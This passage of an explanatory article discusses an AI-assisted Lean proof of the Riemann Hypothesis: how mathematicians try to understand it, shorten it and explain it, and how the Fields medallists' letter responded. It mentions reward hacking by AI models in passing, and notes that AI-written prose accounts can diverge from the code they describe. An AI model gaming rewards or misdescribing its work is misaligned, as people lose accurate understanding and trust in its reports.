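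Tao makes a similar point in interviews summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. He says that solving a problem doesn't always bring a clear explanation, and that the four-colour theorem still lacks one. He calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof, such as which approaches failed and why, the "penumbra". Human authors pick this up over months of work, and it shapes what they emphasise. A model's reasoning trace includes false starts, so it may contain some of this knowledge. The traces behind OpenAI's results could therefore be more useful to mathematicians than the manuscripts.

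In September, 28 Fields medallists applied this argument to the AI companies in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which more than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed. They warned that using open problems to test models could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Woit argues that the problem is one of incentives. Mathematicians earn credit for solving famous problems because solutions have usually required new ideas. The credit is therefore a proxy for understanding, and a company can earn it without contributing any. This is the same reward hacking that models do, except that the reward is the esteem of mathematicians.

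The ideal has never described all of mathematics. Buzzard points out in Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and he thinks this is fine. But each part of such a paper has an author who understands it and whom readers can write to with questions. If a model wrote the whole proof, readers may have only the model to ask.

### Explaining a proof after checking it

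Another view is that people can wait to understand a proof until a proof assistant has accepted it, and then study it with help from AI. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects researchers to divide long proofs into pieces and study them one at a time. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that models will become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs.

Daniel Litt distinguishes between proofs that are hard to understand because nobody has explained them well and proofs so complicated that a person couldn't get through them in a lifetime. Better explanation solves only the first problem. When the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared, nobody could tell which kind it was.

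Levent Alpöge chose not to publish prose. According to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*, he thought it would be wrong to release an unreadable AI-written text, felt guilty about giving the result without an explanation, and promised to write one. He said a written version would be 250,000 pages long, but later said he was joking. According to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London estimated that mathematicians working together could shorten it to under 10,000 pages, perhaps even under 1,000.

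Progress has been faster than that suggests. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that within five days Luke Sernau of Anthropic, some colleagues and Claude had cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines. They also produced a version meant for reading, which is about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the core argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, which number theorists have studied for other reasons. One central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0. The proof uses a much more elaborate version of this idea, building objects that must be highly divisible and limiting how large they can be. A mathematician can remember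 an idea like that and try it on another problem, which nobody could do with the original 17 million lines. This is good evidence that the proof belongs to Litt's first kind.

A long proof can be slow to check even when a person wrote it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher, claims to prove the generalised hypothesis after 12 years of work without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it days later, according to Understanding AI. The argument is in a familiar form, but it has no Lean version, so readers can't yet be certain that it holds. With Alpöge's proof, they were certain of the result from the start but are still piecing together the argument.

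Two much longer accounts of the Lean proof (1,687 and 1,155 pages) are meant to reconstruct it in ordinary mathematical language and link it to the code step by step. AI did much of the writing, and by the end of November nobody independent had reviewed either in full. Their prose could differ from the code, as happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the theorem, but it would mislead anyone who tried to learn the method from the text.
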